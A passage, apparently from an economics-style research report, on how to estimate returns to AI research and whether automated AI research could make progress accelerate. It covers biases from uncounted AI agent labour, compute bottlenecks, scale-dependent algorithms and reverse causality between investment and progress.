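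For an estimate based on a single company, outside research also includes the work of its competitors. Young competitors can grow faster than the company, which would make the estimate of r too high instead of too low.

A higher r does not always make acceleration more likely. In the example with an r of 1.69, suppose AI systems replace the researchers inside the field but cannot do the outside half of the work. Research input is then proportional to the square root of A, so progress would accelerate only if r exceeded 2. If outside research kept growing by 0.2 a year, A would keep growing by 1.1 a year. If outside research stopped growing, progress would slow down. For progress to keep accelerating without any growth in human research, AI systems would have to supply more than 1/1.69, or 59%, of all research input, which means all of the inside half and almost a fifth of the outside half.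 Someone using the uncorrected r of 1.0 would wrongly conclude that automation inside the field is enough to keep progress steady.

### AI labour inside companies

Some unrecorded inputs grow faster than the usual proxies, which makes the estimate of r too high. The clearest example is the work AI systems do inside AI companies, which staff counts leave out. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) reports that AI coding's share of research computing power rose 100-fold in six months. It also reports that the company's internal use of AI agents, measured in tokens (the small units of text that models process), grew about 22-fold over the same period. OpenAI notes that these figures do not measure research progress on their own.

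OpenAI did not publish the share of its research computing power used for AI coding, but the share rose 100-fold in six months and cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. Estimates that use data up to 2025 therefore probably omitted little research input, although even 1% of OpenAI's computing power could do a lot of coding. Cunningham and colleagues similarly know of the 100-fold increase but still assume that research input triples every year, because they think AI labour accounts for a small part of spending and because their figure for the growth of A dates from 2024.

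Later evidence makes AI labour harder to ignore. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives figures for the company's research organisation. Before June, coding agents ran for fewer total hours than its human staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, comparable to a professional salary, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices.

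How much this adds to research input depends on what a day of agent work is worth. The table assumes that staff and A both tripled in the year to August 2026, and that agents contributed almost nothing a year earlier.

| Value of an agent workday, compared with a human one | Total labour, compared with staff alone | r |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 times | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.3 times | 0.80 |
| 25% | 1.8 times | 0.66 |
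| 50% | 2.6 times | 0.54 |
| 100% | 4.1 times | 0.44 |

Two findings support a low value. Agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the tasks of four to eight human hours that they completed successfully, and they did very little high-level planning. But agents may work faster than people, so an hour of agent time could be worth more than an hour of human time.

Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic that allow a rough comparison. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI systems did with only high-level human supervision grew from 1% to 26%. If people did the same amount of work throughout, the total grew by about a third in five months, close to the 10% row in the table. The true increase could be smaller if agents did work that nobody would have paid a person to do, or larger because AI also assisted with the other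 74%.

The values of r in the table are also too low if progress has not yet caught up with the sudden increase in labour. Estimates that count only staff are too high, because the results of AI labour have started to appear in A. Later in July, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had autonomously made several improvements to inference efficiency. An estimate that uses data from 2026 therefore needs a record of agent work and a method that does not assume steady growth.

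A spending-based measure includes the computing power that agents use, but it can still miss part of their contribution. If a company moves computing power from experiments to coding agents, its total spending does not change. But when a new model does more work for the same money, the price of AI labour has effectively fallen, and ordinary chip price indices do not reflect this. If AI labour made up 10% of research spending and its price fell tenfold in a year, research input would grow by 0.23 log points more than the usual calculation suggests.

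### Changes in researcher quality

A headcount treats all researchers as equally productive. If a growing field hires less able people, headcount grows faster than effective research input, and the estimate of r is too low.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, while the share of the workforce in research roughly tripled. They infer ability from earnings. Researchers who moved to other kinds of work earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that the people closest to leaving or entering research are less able than the average researcher. In their model, ability fell mainly because college education expanded, which brought less able students into the pool of potential researchers.

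Correcting for this decline multiplies their predicted long-run economic growth by 1.85. In their model, long-run growth equals r times workforce growth, so r also rises by a factor of 1.85. The same correction would raise the r in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* from about 0.32 to about 0.59, which is still well below 1.

The estimate depends on how well earnings reflect research ability, but other data support it. In an appendix from 2026, Ekerdt and Wu compare inventors by the decade of their first patent, using only the first ten years of each career. After adjusting for the year of the patent, those who started in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. Ekerdt and Wu caution that the later inventors may simply have had less experience. They also find that test scores were lower and more varied in the younger of two generations of scientists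 and engineers, with no such change among other workers.

If the whole correction applied to AI, an r of 1.0 would become 1.85. But staff numbers at AI companies grow so fast that average quality would have to fall by 40% a year to raise r that much. A fall of 10% a year would raise it only to 1.11. Quality may have risen instead, since the field's high pay and prestige attract able people from other professions. In that case, the uncorrected r would be too high.

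The correction matters for automation because a company that doubles its human staff may have to accept weaker candidates, whereas added copies of an AI system are as capable as the original. If the quality of human researchers has fallen, an uncorrected r understates what a larger AI workforce could achieve. Researchers cannot estimate the size of this effect from headcount data, because weaker recruits and duplicated effort both make added staff less productive.

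### Measuring spillovers between firms

*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) estimates how much firms benefit from research done elsewhere by separating two effects of a firm's research on other firms. The research can give them useful ideas, but it can also take away their customers. These effects partly cancel, so a simple comparison of one firm's research with another's performance could miss both.

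The researchers separate these effects by measuring how close firms are in technology and in the markets they serve. Two firms may patent similar inventions but sell to different customers, or sell to the same customers but use different technologies. For each firm i, the outside research it can draw on is

outside research = Σ (technological closeness of i and j) × (research of j)

where the sum covers all other firms j. A matching sum uses closeness in product markets. Regressing a firm's performance on both sums and on its own research then gives separate estimates of the two effects.

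Similar firms may all invest more in research when a shared technology looks promising, which could be mistaken for a spillover. Bloom and colleagues therefore use changes in federal and state tax incentives as an instrument for research spending. A tax break that lowers one firm's research costs changes the amount of research that firms working on similar technology can learn from, without making the technology more promising.

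In a study of US firms between 1980 and 2001, Bloom and colleagues found that the benefits of shared ideas outweighed the losses from competition, and that research returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it. The working-paper version, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2007), also reports spillovers in a closer analysis of three high-technology sectors. These results make it plausible that outside research matters a lot in AI. But they compare the economic value of research to firms and to society, so they do not show what share of AI progress comes from outside the field.

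The study also found that smaller firms benefited others less because they worked more in technological niches. Counting every AI paper or organisation equally may likewise exaggerate the contribution of specialised work that few others use.

Applying the method to AI would require yearly figures for research input and algorithmic efficiency at each company, along with the research input of universities and related fields. It would also require a measure of how close these groups are. Patents would be a poor measure because companies can keep valuable training methods secret. Citations between fields and staff moves between organisations might work better.

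A suitable instrument would be harder to find. Many of the leading US AI companies are based in California, so changes in state tax incentives would affect them in similar ways. Grants of computing time to universities might work instead, if a funding agency chose among equally good applications by lottery. Some areas of academic research would then grow for reasons unrelated to their promise, and researchers could check whether company models later improved faster in those areas.

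Such a study would estimate how much weight outside research should have in I. Correcting r would also require knowing how fast outside research grew, and Ho and Whitfill could not find out how much computing power academic researchers had used over time.

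## Growth in computing power as a confounder

Computing power can distort an estimate of r in two ways. Researchers use it to test ideas, so it is a research input, but counts of staff and papers leave it out. Companies also use it to train the models whose performance shows how good their algorithms are, so gains from larger training runs can be mistaken for better algorithms. Both uses have grown quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite 3.3-fold annual growth in total AI computing capacity.

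### Experimental compute as a missing input

A simple way to include experimental compute is to write research input as

I = K^κ L^(1−κ)

where K is experimental compute, L is research labour and κ is the elasticity of research input with respect to compute. If κ is 0.67, 1% more compute adds 0.67% to research input. In steady growth, an estimate that counts only staff gives

g_A/g_L = r × (1 + κ(g_K/g_L − 1))

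An estimate of r that leaves out compute is too high if compute grows faster than staff, and the error increases with κ. If both grow at the same rate, leaving out compute does not affect the estimate.

At OpenAI, compute grew faster. Ho and Whitfill's figures for the years after ChatGPT's release are 1.3 a year for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency. Staff alone gives an r of 1.1/0.85, or 1.29, which implies acceleration. With κ at 0.67, the result is

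r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

The value of κ comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute's share of the two is 59%. Ho and Whitfill get about 75% when they count only research staff and include equity and a broader range of research spending. They use the average of the two estimates.

However, 0.96 is the response to growth in both inputs, and better AI software would expand only one of them. After full automation on a fixed stock of computers, L is proportional to A but K is constant. Research input then grows in proportion to A^(1−κ), and progress accelerates only if

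(1 − κ) r > 1

For OpenAI, the left side is about 0.32.

| Compute elasticity κ | r with both inputs | Strength of a loop that expands only labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.23 |

The difference between 1.29 and 0.32 greatly affects forecasts. If λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency after automation takes 4.5 months, the first four doublings take 14 months with the staff-only estimate and 44 months with fixed compute. With κ at two-thirds, r would have to exceed 3 for the loop to sustain itself. For r to be that high, given how fast OpenAI's research input grew, its algorithmic efficiency would have had to improve more than 30-fold a year.

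This second correction is needed even when the first is not. Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experimental compute both triple every year, so leaving out compute would not change their r of 1. But if κ is two-thirds, a loop on fixed compute has a strength of only a third.

The same problem affects the forecast by Chan and colleagues that progress could become ten times faster within about 17 months. They define r as the response to research labour alone, with the stock of compute roughly constant. Yet the estimates they use, which range from 1.2 to 1.9, come from years when compute was growing rapidly. Ho and Whitfill calculate that a κ of two-thirds would bring all of these estimates below 1. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the upward bias, but they leave compute bottlenecks out of their forecast for simplicity.

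The figure of 0.32 is uncertain. Ho and Whitfill measure compute by spending, so if prices fell, the quantity of compute grew faster than 1.3 a year. If prices fell by 25% a year, r would be 0.82 and the loop's strength would be 0.27.

Better algorithms could also make experiments cheaper, so that the same computers could run more of them. If doubling A doubled the number of experiments as well as the number of AI researchers, the loop would no longer lose two-thirds of its strength. But the same effect must then have operated in the past, which means that research input grew faster than the OpenAI figures suggest. Adding the growth of A to the growth of compute gives

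r = 1.1 / (0.67 × (1.3 + 1.1) + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.58

The loop's strength is also 0.58, because both inputs now grow with A. Reducing the compute each experiment needs therefore helps, but not enough to reach the threshold at these growth rates.

Companies could also move compute from final training runs to experiments, though there may be little left to move. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Moving all of it to experiments would produce a one-time increase of about 11% in experimental compute.

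### Whether researchers can replace computing power

All of these calculations hold κ constant, however far labour outgrows compute. In practice, a company with millions of AI researchers and few computers for experiments might find either that careful thought replaces most experiments or that nearly everyone is waiting for results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, allow for both possibilities by writing research input as

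F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ sets the weight of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If σ is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute. If σ is below 1, compute eventually limits research however much labour there is. The earlier formula, with a constant κ, is the case where σ equals 1.

The table shows how much research input grows when labour increases but compute doesn't, if compute initially has two-thirds of the weight.

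| σ | Ten times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.9 | 2.0 times | 3.6 times | 38 times |
| 1 | 2.2 times | 4.6 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 3.2 times | 20 times | No limit |

When σ is above 1, progress accelerates in the long run if r is above 1. When σ equals 1, it accelerates if (1 − γ)r is above 1. When σ is below 1, it accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers. But these long-run conditions exaggerate the difference between a σ of 0.9 and a σ of 1. With 100 times the labour, research input grows 3.6-fold if σ is 0.9 and 4.6-fold if σ is 1.

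Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. How much more depends on σ:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and companies respond with 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2. A regression on 27 yearly observations gives a σ of 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute.

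The second version of their model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. This number depends on K/T, where T is the compute used for training. As models grow, each such experiment needs more compute, so its cost can rise even while chips get cheaper. The estimation equation becomes

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

and σ falls to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

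The two versions therefore lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. Compute per employee rose strongly as the price of compute fell, which suggests that companies were replacing labour with compute. But experiments near the frontier became more expensive relative to wages, and companies did not replace them with labour.

Neither result is reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant for the whole decade. Research compute therefore adds no information once the regression accounts for training compute, and the estimate of σ depends only on how headcount moved with prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

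A σ of zero also conflicts with the companies' behaviour. It would mean that a company keeps a fixed number of employees for each frontier experiment, so if the number of experiments was constant, headcount should have been constant too. But in Whitfill and Wu's data, headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024, so either the number of experiments grew or the model is wrong.

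The estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to analytical choices. It drops to 1.49 for the years since 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold.

Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ. The change counts against the first version but doesn't establish the second, because adding a variable can make the estimate worse if both models are wrong. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07 using a model that leaves out this bottleneck.

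### Substitution or a change in technology

More years of the same data might not settle the value of σ. The regression assumes that companies use more compute per employee only because its relative price falls. But they may also do so because new methods make compute more useful at any price. The discovery that larger neural networks reliably perform better, for example, would lead a company to buy more computers even if prices stayed the same.

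With such a change in technology, the growth of compute per employee becomes

growth of K/L = σ × (growth of w/p) + b

where b is the yearly shift towards compute at constant prices. Suppose that wages rise by 0.4 a year relative to the price of compute, and compute per employee rises by 1.0 a year, both in natural logarithms. All of the following combinations fit perfectly.

| σ | Shift towards compute, b | Can labour make up for fixed compute? |
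|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.6 | Partly |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | Only up to a limit |

If both trends are steady, another decade of data would fit the same combinations of σ and b, so σ is not identified. The regression assumes that b is zero. If technology has shifted towards compute, this assumption makes the estimate of σ too high and a compute bottleneck look less likely than it is.

Whitfill and Wu also note that if researchers become more productive, their wages may rise while each uses more compute, which would look like a response to prices. They therefore use local wages for skilled workers as an instrument, since these affect what a company pays but should not directly affect its research methods. The estimates hardly change, at 2.77 and 0.13. However, the regressions adjust only for permanent differences between companies, not for trends the companies share. If local wages rose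 over the same decade in which research methods came to rely more on compute, the instrument would not separate the effect of wages from the change in methods.

Price differences between companies in the same year would be more informative, because a shift in technology that affects all companies equally would cancel out. But the data cover only four companies, some for just a few years, so they contain little of this variation.

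### Algorithms that work better at larger scale

The growth of A is also uncertain, because the measured value of an algorithm can depend on how much compute a company uses for training. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for specific innovations that could explain an earlier estimate that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023.

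Gundlach and colleagues began with a small modern Transformer, replaced its components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most individual improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, including the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older type of neural network. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after including published estimates for better data and other untested innovations, they reached only about 76-fold, which leaves a gap of roughly 290-fold.

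They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes and compared how quickly each improved with compute. For both, the avoidable part of the prediction error fell as a power of training compute, but the exponent was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. The compute that an LSTM needs to match a Transformer therefore grows faster than the Transformer's own compute. The saving from using a Transformer is proportional to

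C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C^0.39

where C is the Transformer's training compute. Every tenfold increase in C makes the saving about 2.4 times as large. In the experiments, it rose from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. For an early version of the Transformer, they project 352-fold at those of 2023.

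A change in how companies divide training compute between model size and data also mattered more at larger scale. In 2020, an influential study recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. A 2022 study found that the amount of training data should grow just as fast as the model. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction raised efficiency 3.7-fold at 2023 compute levels. In their reconstruction, efficiency improved about 3,360-fold in total, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that gain, measured in logarithms.

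Measured efficiency can therefore rise without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues find that if companies train the same kind of Transformer every year but with exponentially more compute, its efficiency relative to an LSTM improves by about 63% a year. If research input triples every year, dividing the growth rates gives an r of 0.44. Compared with an earlier Transformer that scales in the same way, its efficiency doesn't improve, and r is zero.

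Slower progress at small scale gives a lower r. Cunningham and colleagues cite rates from Gundlach and colleagues of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Over eleven years, these rates produce gains of 100-fold and 22,000-fold. The table adds two other figures from Gundlach and colleagues, for training runs of about 10^16 operations and for their own reconstruction of progress at the frontier.

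| Scale of training | Yearly gain in efficiency | r if research input triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| About 10^16 operations | 1.3-fold | 0.25 |
| Small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Frontier, reconstructed from experiments | 2.1-fold | 0.68 |
| Frontier | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |

The estimates in the first two rows would be closer to what researchers would have observed if compute had stayed at a small scale since 2012. Growth in compute would then account for more than half of the frontier r, so an estimate that ignored this growth would be too high for a loop on fixed compute.

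The size of this error is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to training runs with roughly 100,000 times as much compute or more. They estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, with the results at 10^16 operations held fixed, gives a range of 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, which corresponds to an r of 0.51 to 0.87. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. The study stops in 2023, so it doesn't cover reasoning models or recent advances in post-training.

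Estimates from more recent models have not resolved the question. Ho, Denain and colleagues found a sixfold yearly gain for models up to 2025, but they had too few suitable models to test whether the gain depended on scale. If research input triples every year, their figure implies an r of about 1.6, which is too high if any of the gain came from growing compute.

### Companies choose how much compute to use

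Even if every algorithm worked equally well at every scale, a statistical model could still overestimate or underestimate the effect of compute. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that companies decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. Public data show the size of a training run but not the quality of its algorithms, so a regression can fail to separate their effects.

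The regression underestimates algorithmic progress if the companies with the best algorithms also train on the most data, because it attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data. It overestimates progress if companies with weaker algorithms use more data to compensate. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns that the size of these errors depends on how much hidden quality varies.

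Some evidence suggests that existing estimates are too high. In controlled experiments, where the algorithm stays the same, the exponent that describes how performance improves with data is about 0.37. The 2024 study behind the 22,000-fold figure estimated it at 0.04. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so Whitfill calculates that the true rate is about a ninth of the estimate. With research input tripling every year, r would fall from about 0.95 to 0.11. Whitfill considers this a first-pass estimate because the two studies differ in many other ways. The 2024 study attributes the discrepancy to the scale of the models in its data.

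### When better algorithms need more compute

Researchers usually infer algorithmic efficiency from the formula

C = A × T

where C is an index of AI capability and T is training compute, so A is C divided by T. In this formula, doubling A is always worth as much as doubling T. Cunningham and colleagues regard the experiments on LSTMs and Transformers as conclusive evidence that this is wrong, and they propose an extreme alternative:

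C = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A and T are both 100, so C is 10,000. Doubling A alone leaves C at 10,000, doubling T alone raises it to 20,000, and doubling both raises it to 40,000.

Suppose that A has always been larger than T. Capability is then T², and dividing it by T gives T, so measured algorithmic efficiency grows exactly as fast as training compute, whatever researchers do. With compute growing fivefold and research input tripling each year, r would appear to be ln 5/ln 3, or 1.46. But if compute stopped growing, progress would stop immediately, however many researchers were working. If A were instead smaller than T, dividing capability by T would measure A correctly, and better algorithms would raise capability until A caught up with T.

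The alternative explanation is that researchers found large-scale methods because they were looking for them. Compute was growing, so companies had little reason to develop algorithms for small training runs. They also had little reason to develop algorithms that needed far more compute than they had, and no way to test them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if compute were fixed, researchers or AI systems might instead find ways to make ever better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Rapid self-improvement could then still be possible, but research would have to change direction.

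If so, the small-scale r of 0.37 may be too low, because the 1.5-fold yearly gain was partly a by-product of research aimed at larger models. But no one has measured how fast progress would be if most researchers worked on small-scale efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues also note that an innovation can look unremarkable in small experiments and become valuable only at large scale, so limited compute could make good ideas harder to recognise as well as harder to use.

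Even if compute stopped growing, a new scale-dependent algorithm could bring large gains at once, because leading companies already have enough computers for very large training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that scale dependence can support arguments for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model. Forethought considers scale dependence only weak evidence that past progress is a bad guide to the future.

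### What flat compute would reveal

A period in which compute stopped growing while companies kept hiring would help separate these explanations. Suppose OpenAI's staff kept growing at a rate of 0.85 a year, with λ equal to 1. If compute played no role in research, efficiency would keep tripling every year. If κ were two-thirds, yearly efficiency growth would fall to about 1.9-fold after one year and 1.6-fold after two, and eventually settle at 1.3-fold. If labour could not replace compute at all, efficiency would eventually stop growing.

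How quickly progress slowed would also be informative. A shortage of experimental compute would slow progress gradually, because existing computers could still run as many experiments as before while ideas became harder to find. But measured gains that came only from larger training runs would disappear as soon as those runs stopped growing. Progress might recover if researchers then turned to methods that suit fixed compute, so an estimate from a short pause could understate the long-run r.

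One year would probably be too short to distinguish continued tripling from the slower rate of 1.9-fold, since the confidence interval for language models, 0.59 to 1.66 a year, includes both. Compute would also have to stop growing across the industry, because a single company with flat compute could still adopt methods its competitors had developed on larger computers. No such halt has occurred in the years the estimates cover, but randomising research teams' compute budgets could imitate part of one.

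## Reverse causality between progress and investment

Companies usually change their research effort in response to how the research is going. More research brings more progress, but visible progress also attracts funding, staff and new competitors. Economists call this two-way causation simultaneity. When research input and progress rise together, researchers can't tell from the data alone how much each contributed to the other.

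### The size and direction of the error

Let g be the logarithm of the pace of progress, g_A, and let i be the logarithm of research input, both measured as deviations from what the level of A would predict. Two equations then describe the relationship:

g = λi + e

i = φg + v

Here λ is the effect of research on progress, and φ is the effect of progress on research. If φ is 0.5, 1% faster progress leads to 0.5% more research input. The term e includes everything else that changes the pace of progress, such as a lucky discovery, and v includes everything else that changes investment, such as a rise in interest rates.

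A regression of g on i gives the right λ only if i is unrelated to e. But a lucky discovery raises g, which then changes i. Solving the two equations together gives

i = (φe + v)/(1 − λφ)

so i depends on e unless φ is zero. If e and v are independent, with variances σ_e² and σ_v², the regression estimate converges to

(λσ_v² + φσ_e²)/(σ_v² + φ²σ_e²)

as the data accumulate. With equal variances, this simplifies to (λ + φ)/(1 + φ²).

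Suppose the true λ is 0.5. If investors fund more research when progress is fast, and φ is 0.5, the regression gives 1/1.25, or 0.8. Some of the extra research was funded because progress was already fast, so the regression overstates the effect of research on progress.

Now suppose that companies spend more to offset a slowdown, perhaps because they have promised customers steady improvement, and φ is −0.5. The regression then gives an estimate of zero, even though research effort is as effective as before, because effort is highest when progress would otherwise be slowest.

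The table shows the estimate of λ for other cases. The true value is always 0.5.

| φ | v varies more (σ_v² = 4σ_e²) | Equal variances | e varies more (σ_e² = 4σ_v²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.35 | 0 | −0.75 |
| −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.24 | −0.40 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 1.25 |

The error is small when most changes in investment have causes unrelated to progress, but it can exceed λ when most of them respond to progress.

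An overestimate of λ also raises the estimate of β, because A has risen along with research input. If the shocks in e are short-lived, the error in β is about g_I/g_A times the error in λ. In steady growth, both parameters are wrong by the same percentage, so r is unaffected, but the predicted acceleration is still wrong. If the true values are 0.5 for λ and 0.4 for β, estimates of 0.8 and 0.64 give the correct r of 1.25, but the gap between the parameters is 0.16 instead of 0.10. The equation's solution would then reach infinity in about 63% of the correct time.

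When growth is not steady, r changes too. Erdil and colleagues warn that their chess results could overstate or understate the effect of testing on progress, depending on how developers react when the engine seems easy to improve. They think the problem could overturn their finding that testing matters at all. If their λ of 0.39 is too high by the same proportion as in the example above, the true r for Stockfish is about 0.6 rather than 0.82. If instead developers tested more when progress slowed, and this lowered the estimate of λ from 0.54 to 0.39, the true r is 1. These corrections are approximate because they treat the estimates as if they came from a linear regression.

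### When investment simply follows progress

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input avoids the regression, but reverse causality can still distort the result. If investors raise research input (I) by 1% whenever efficiency (A) improves by 1%, the two always grow at the same rate. The ratio g_A/g_I is then exactly 1 because of how investors behave, whatever the returns to research are.

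In the following example, λ is 0.5 and efficiency initially triples every year.

| True r | g_A/g_I | Yearly growth of efficiency after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 2.2-fold |
| 1 | 1 | 3-fold |
| 1.25 | 1 | 5.1-fold |

Only the change in the pace of progress distinguishes the three cases, and it is hard to measure. The growth rates in the last column range from 0.78 to 1.64 in natural logarithms, all within the 95% confidence interval of 0.59 to 1.66 for the growth rate of language model efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

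This matters because several estimates for AI are close to 1. One would expect a ratio near 1 if research were just sustaining steady growth, but also if investors were raising spending roughly in line with results while r was well above or below 1.

### How AI investment has responded to results

OpenAI's staff and computing budget grew rapidly after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. This growth is consistent with a positive φ but doesn't measure it, because OpenAI may have planned much of the expansion before it knew how popular ChatGPT would be. Measuring φ would require comparing actual hiring and funding with what companies and investors had planned before they saw the result.

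Cunningham and colleagues include a similar response in their model of AI progress. In the model, better AI raises economic output, which pays for more computing power and data, and these may in turn relieve bottlenecks in research. This feedback loop could contribute to acceleration, but it works by buying more computers, so it can't speed up software progress on a fixed stock of them. Historical data combine the effects of this loop with those of AI software helping to improve itself.

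There is also some evidence that companies spend more after a setback. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. The setback was a loss of access to markets or technology, not a slowdown in discoveries, so the study is only indirect evidence for a negative φ.

The sign of φ may also depend on whose investment is measured. A breakthrough at one AI company may attract money to the whole industry, while a rival that has fallen behind hires more researchers to catch up. A regression on industry totals could then overestimate λ, and one that compares companies could underestimate it.

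Success can also distort the measure of research input. A breakthrough may attract many newcomers who apply the new method to other problems without making it more efficient. A count of authors or papers includes these newcomers or their work, which makes the estimate of r too low.

### Why timing is an unreliable guide

Checking which came first does not settle whether investment caused progress or the reverse, because companies and investors act on what they expect. Suppose a company discovers in January that a new training method works well in small tests. It hires 100 researchers in March and releases a better model in September. Hiring rose six months before measured progress did, but the discovery came before both, and the new staff may have contributed little.

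A regression with a time lag has the same problem. Suppose that research has no effect on progress, but investors can foresee next year's progress and raise research input by 0.5% for every additional 1% of progress they expect. If the other influences on investment vary as much as progress does, regressing next year's progress on this year's research input gives a λ of 0.4 instead of zero.

*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) cites evidence that stock returns predict growth in output and productivity years later. The usual explanation is that share prices reflect new ideas long before those ideas raise productivity. The paper's regressions therefore include past stock returns in high-tech, manufacturing and health industries, to control for changes in productivity that investors could already foresee.

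People can also anticipate research spending. After the US Congress approves more money for research, the resulting stock of government research takes eight to ten years to peak, but companies and universities can start preparing as soon as they know the money is coming. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore date each change to when the funding decision took effect, not when agencies spent the money.

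### What an instrument must do

An instrument, z, has to meet two conditions. The relevance condition is that z changes research input. The exclusion condition is that z has no connection with progress except through research input. In the notation above, z must be related to i but not to e. The first equation implies

cov(g, z) = λ cov(i, z) + cov(e, z)

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how closely two quantities vary together. Under the exclusion condition the last term is zero, so λ is cov(g, z)/cov(i, z).

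Suppose a tax break raises research input by 10% and the pace of progress then rises by 5%. If the tax break affects progress only through research, λ is 0.5. But if it also lets companies buy better equipment, which adds another 1% to the pace, the estimate becomes 0.6. The same side effect biases the estimate much more when the instrument is weak. If the tax break raised research input by only 2%, the pace would rise by 1% through research and 1% through equipment, and the estimate would be 1.0.

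Researchers can check relevance in the data, but they have to argue for exclusion because they cannot observe the error term e. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument for chess but found none that met their standard. They sensibly required plenty of data and an exclusion condition clearly more plausible than the assumption they already had to make, that testing didn't respond to progress at all.

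Volunteers supply much of the computing power for Stockfish's tests, so a rise in electricity prices might reduce testing for reasons unrelated to chess. But the effect would probably be too small to detect among the other changes in testing, and volunteers in different countries pay different prices. A wave of public interest in chess would have a larger effect on testing, but it could also bring in new programmers whose ideas wouldn't be captured by the number of tests.

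### How economists have found independent variation

Military spending is one source of variation, because governments often change it for geopolitical reasons. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) studies industries across OECD countries and individual companies in France. Governments may choose to fund industries that are already doing well, so the paper uses predicted changes in defence research as an instrument for government funding. A 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research, and the additional private research raised productivity.

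This response complicates any estimate that counts research from only one source of funding. Suppose the government pays for a fifth of the research in an industry. If it spends 10% more and companies respond with 5.5% more, total research rises by 6.4%. Someone who counted only the government's contribution would record an increase of 2% and overestimate the effect of research more than threefold.

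Defence budgets might not work as an instrument for AI today. Governments may raise military spending on AI because the technology is improving quickly, which would violate the exclusion condition.

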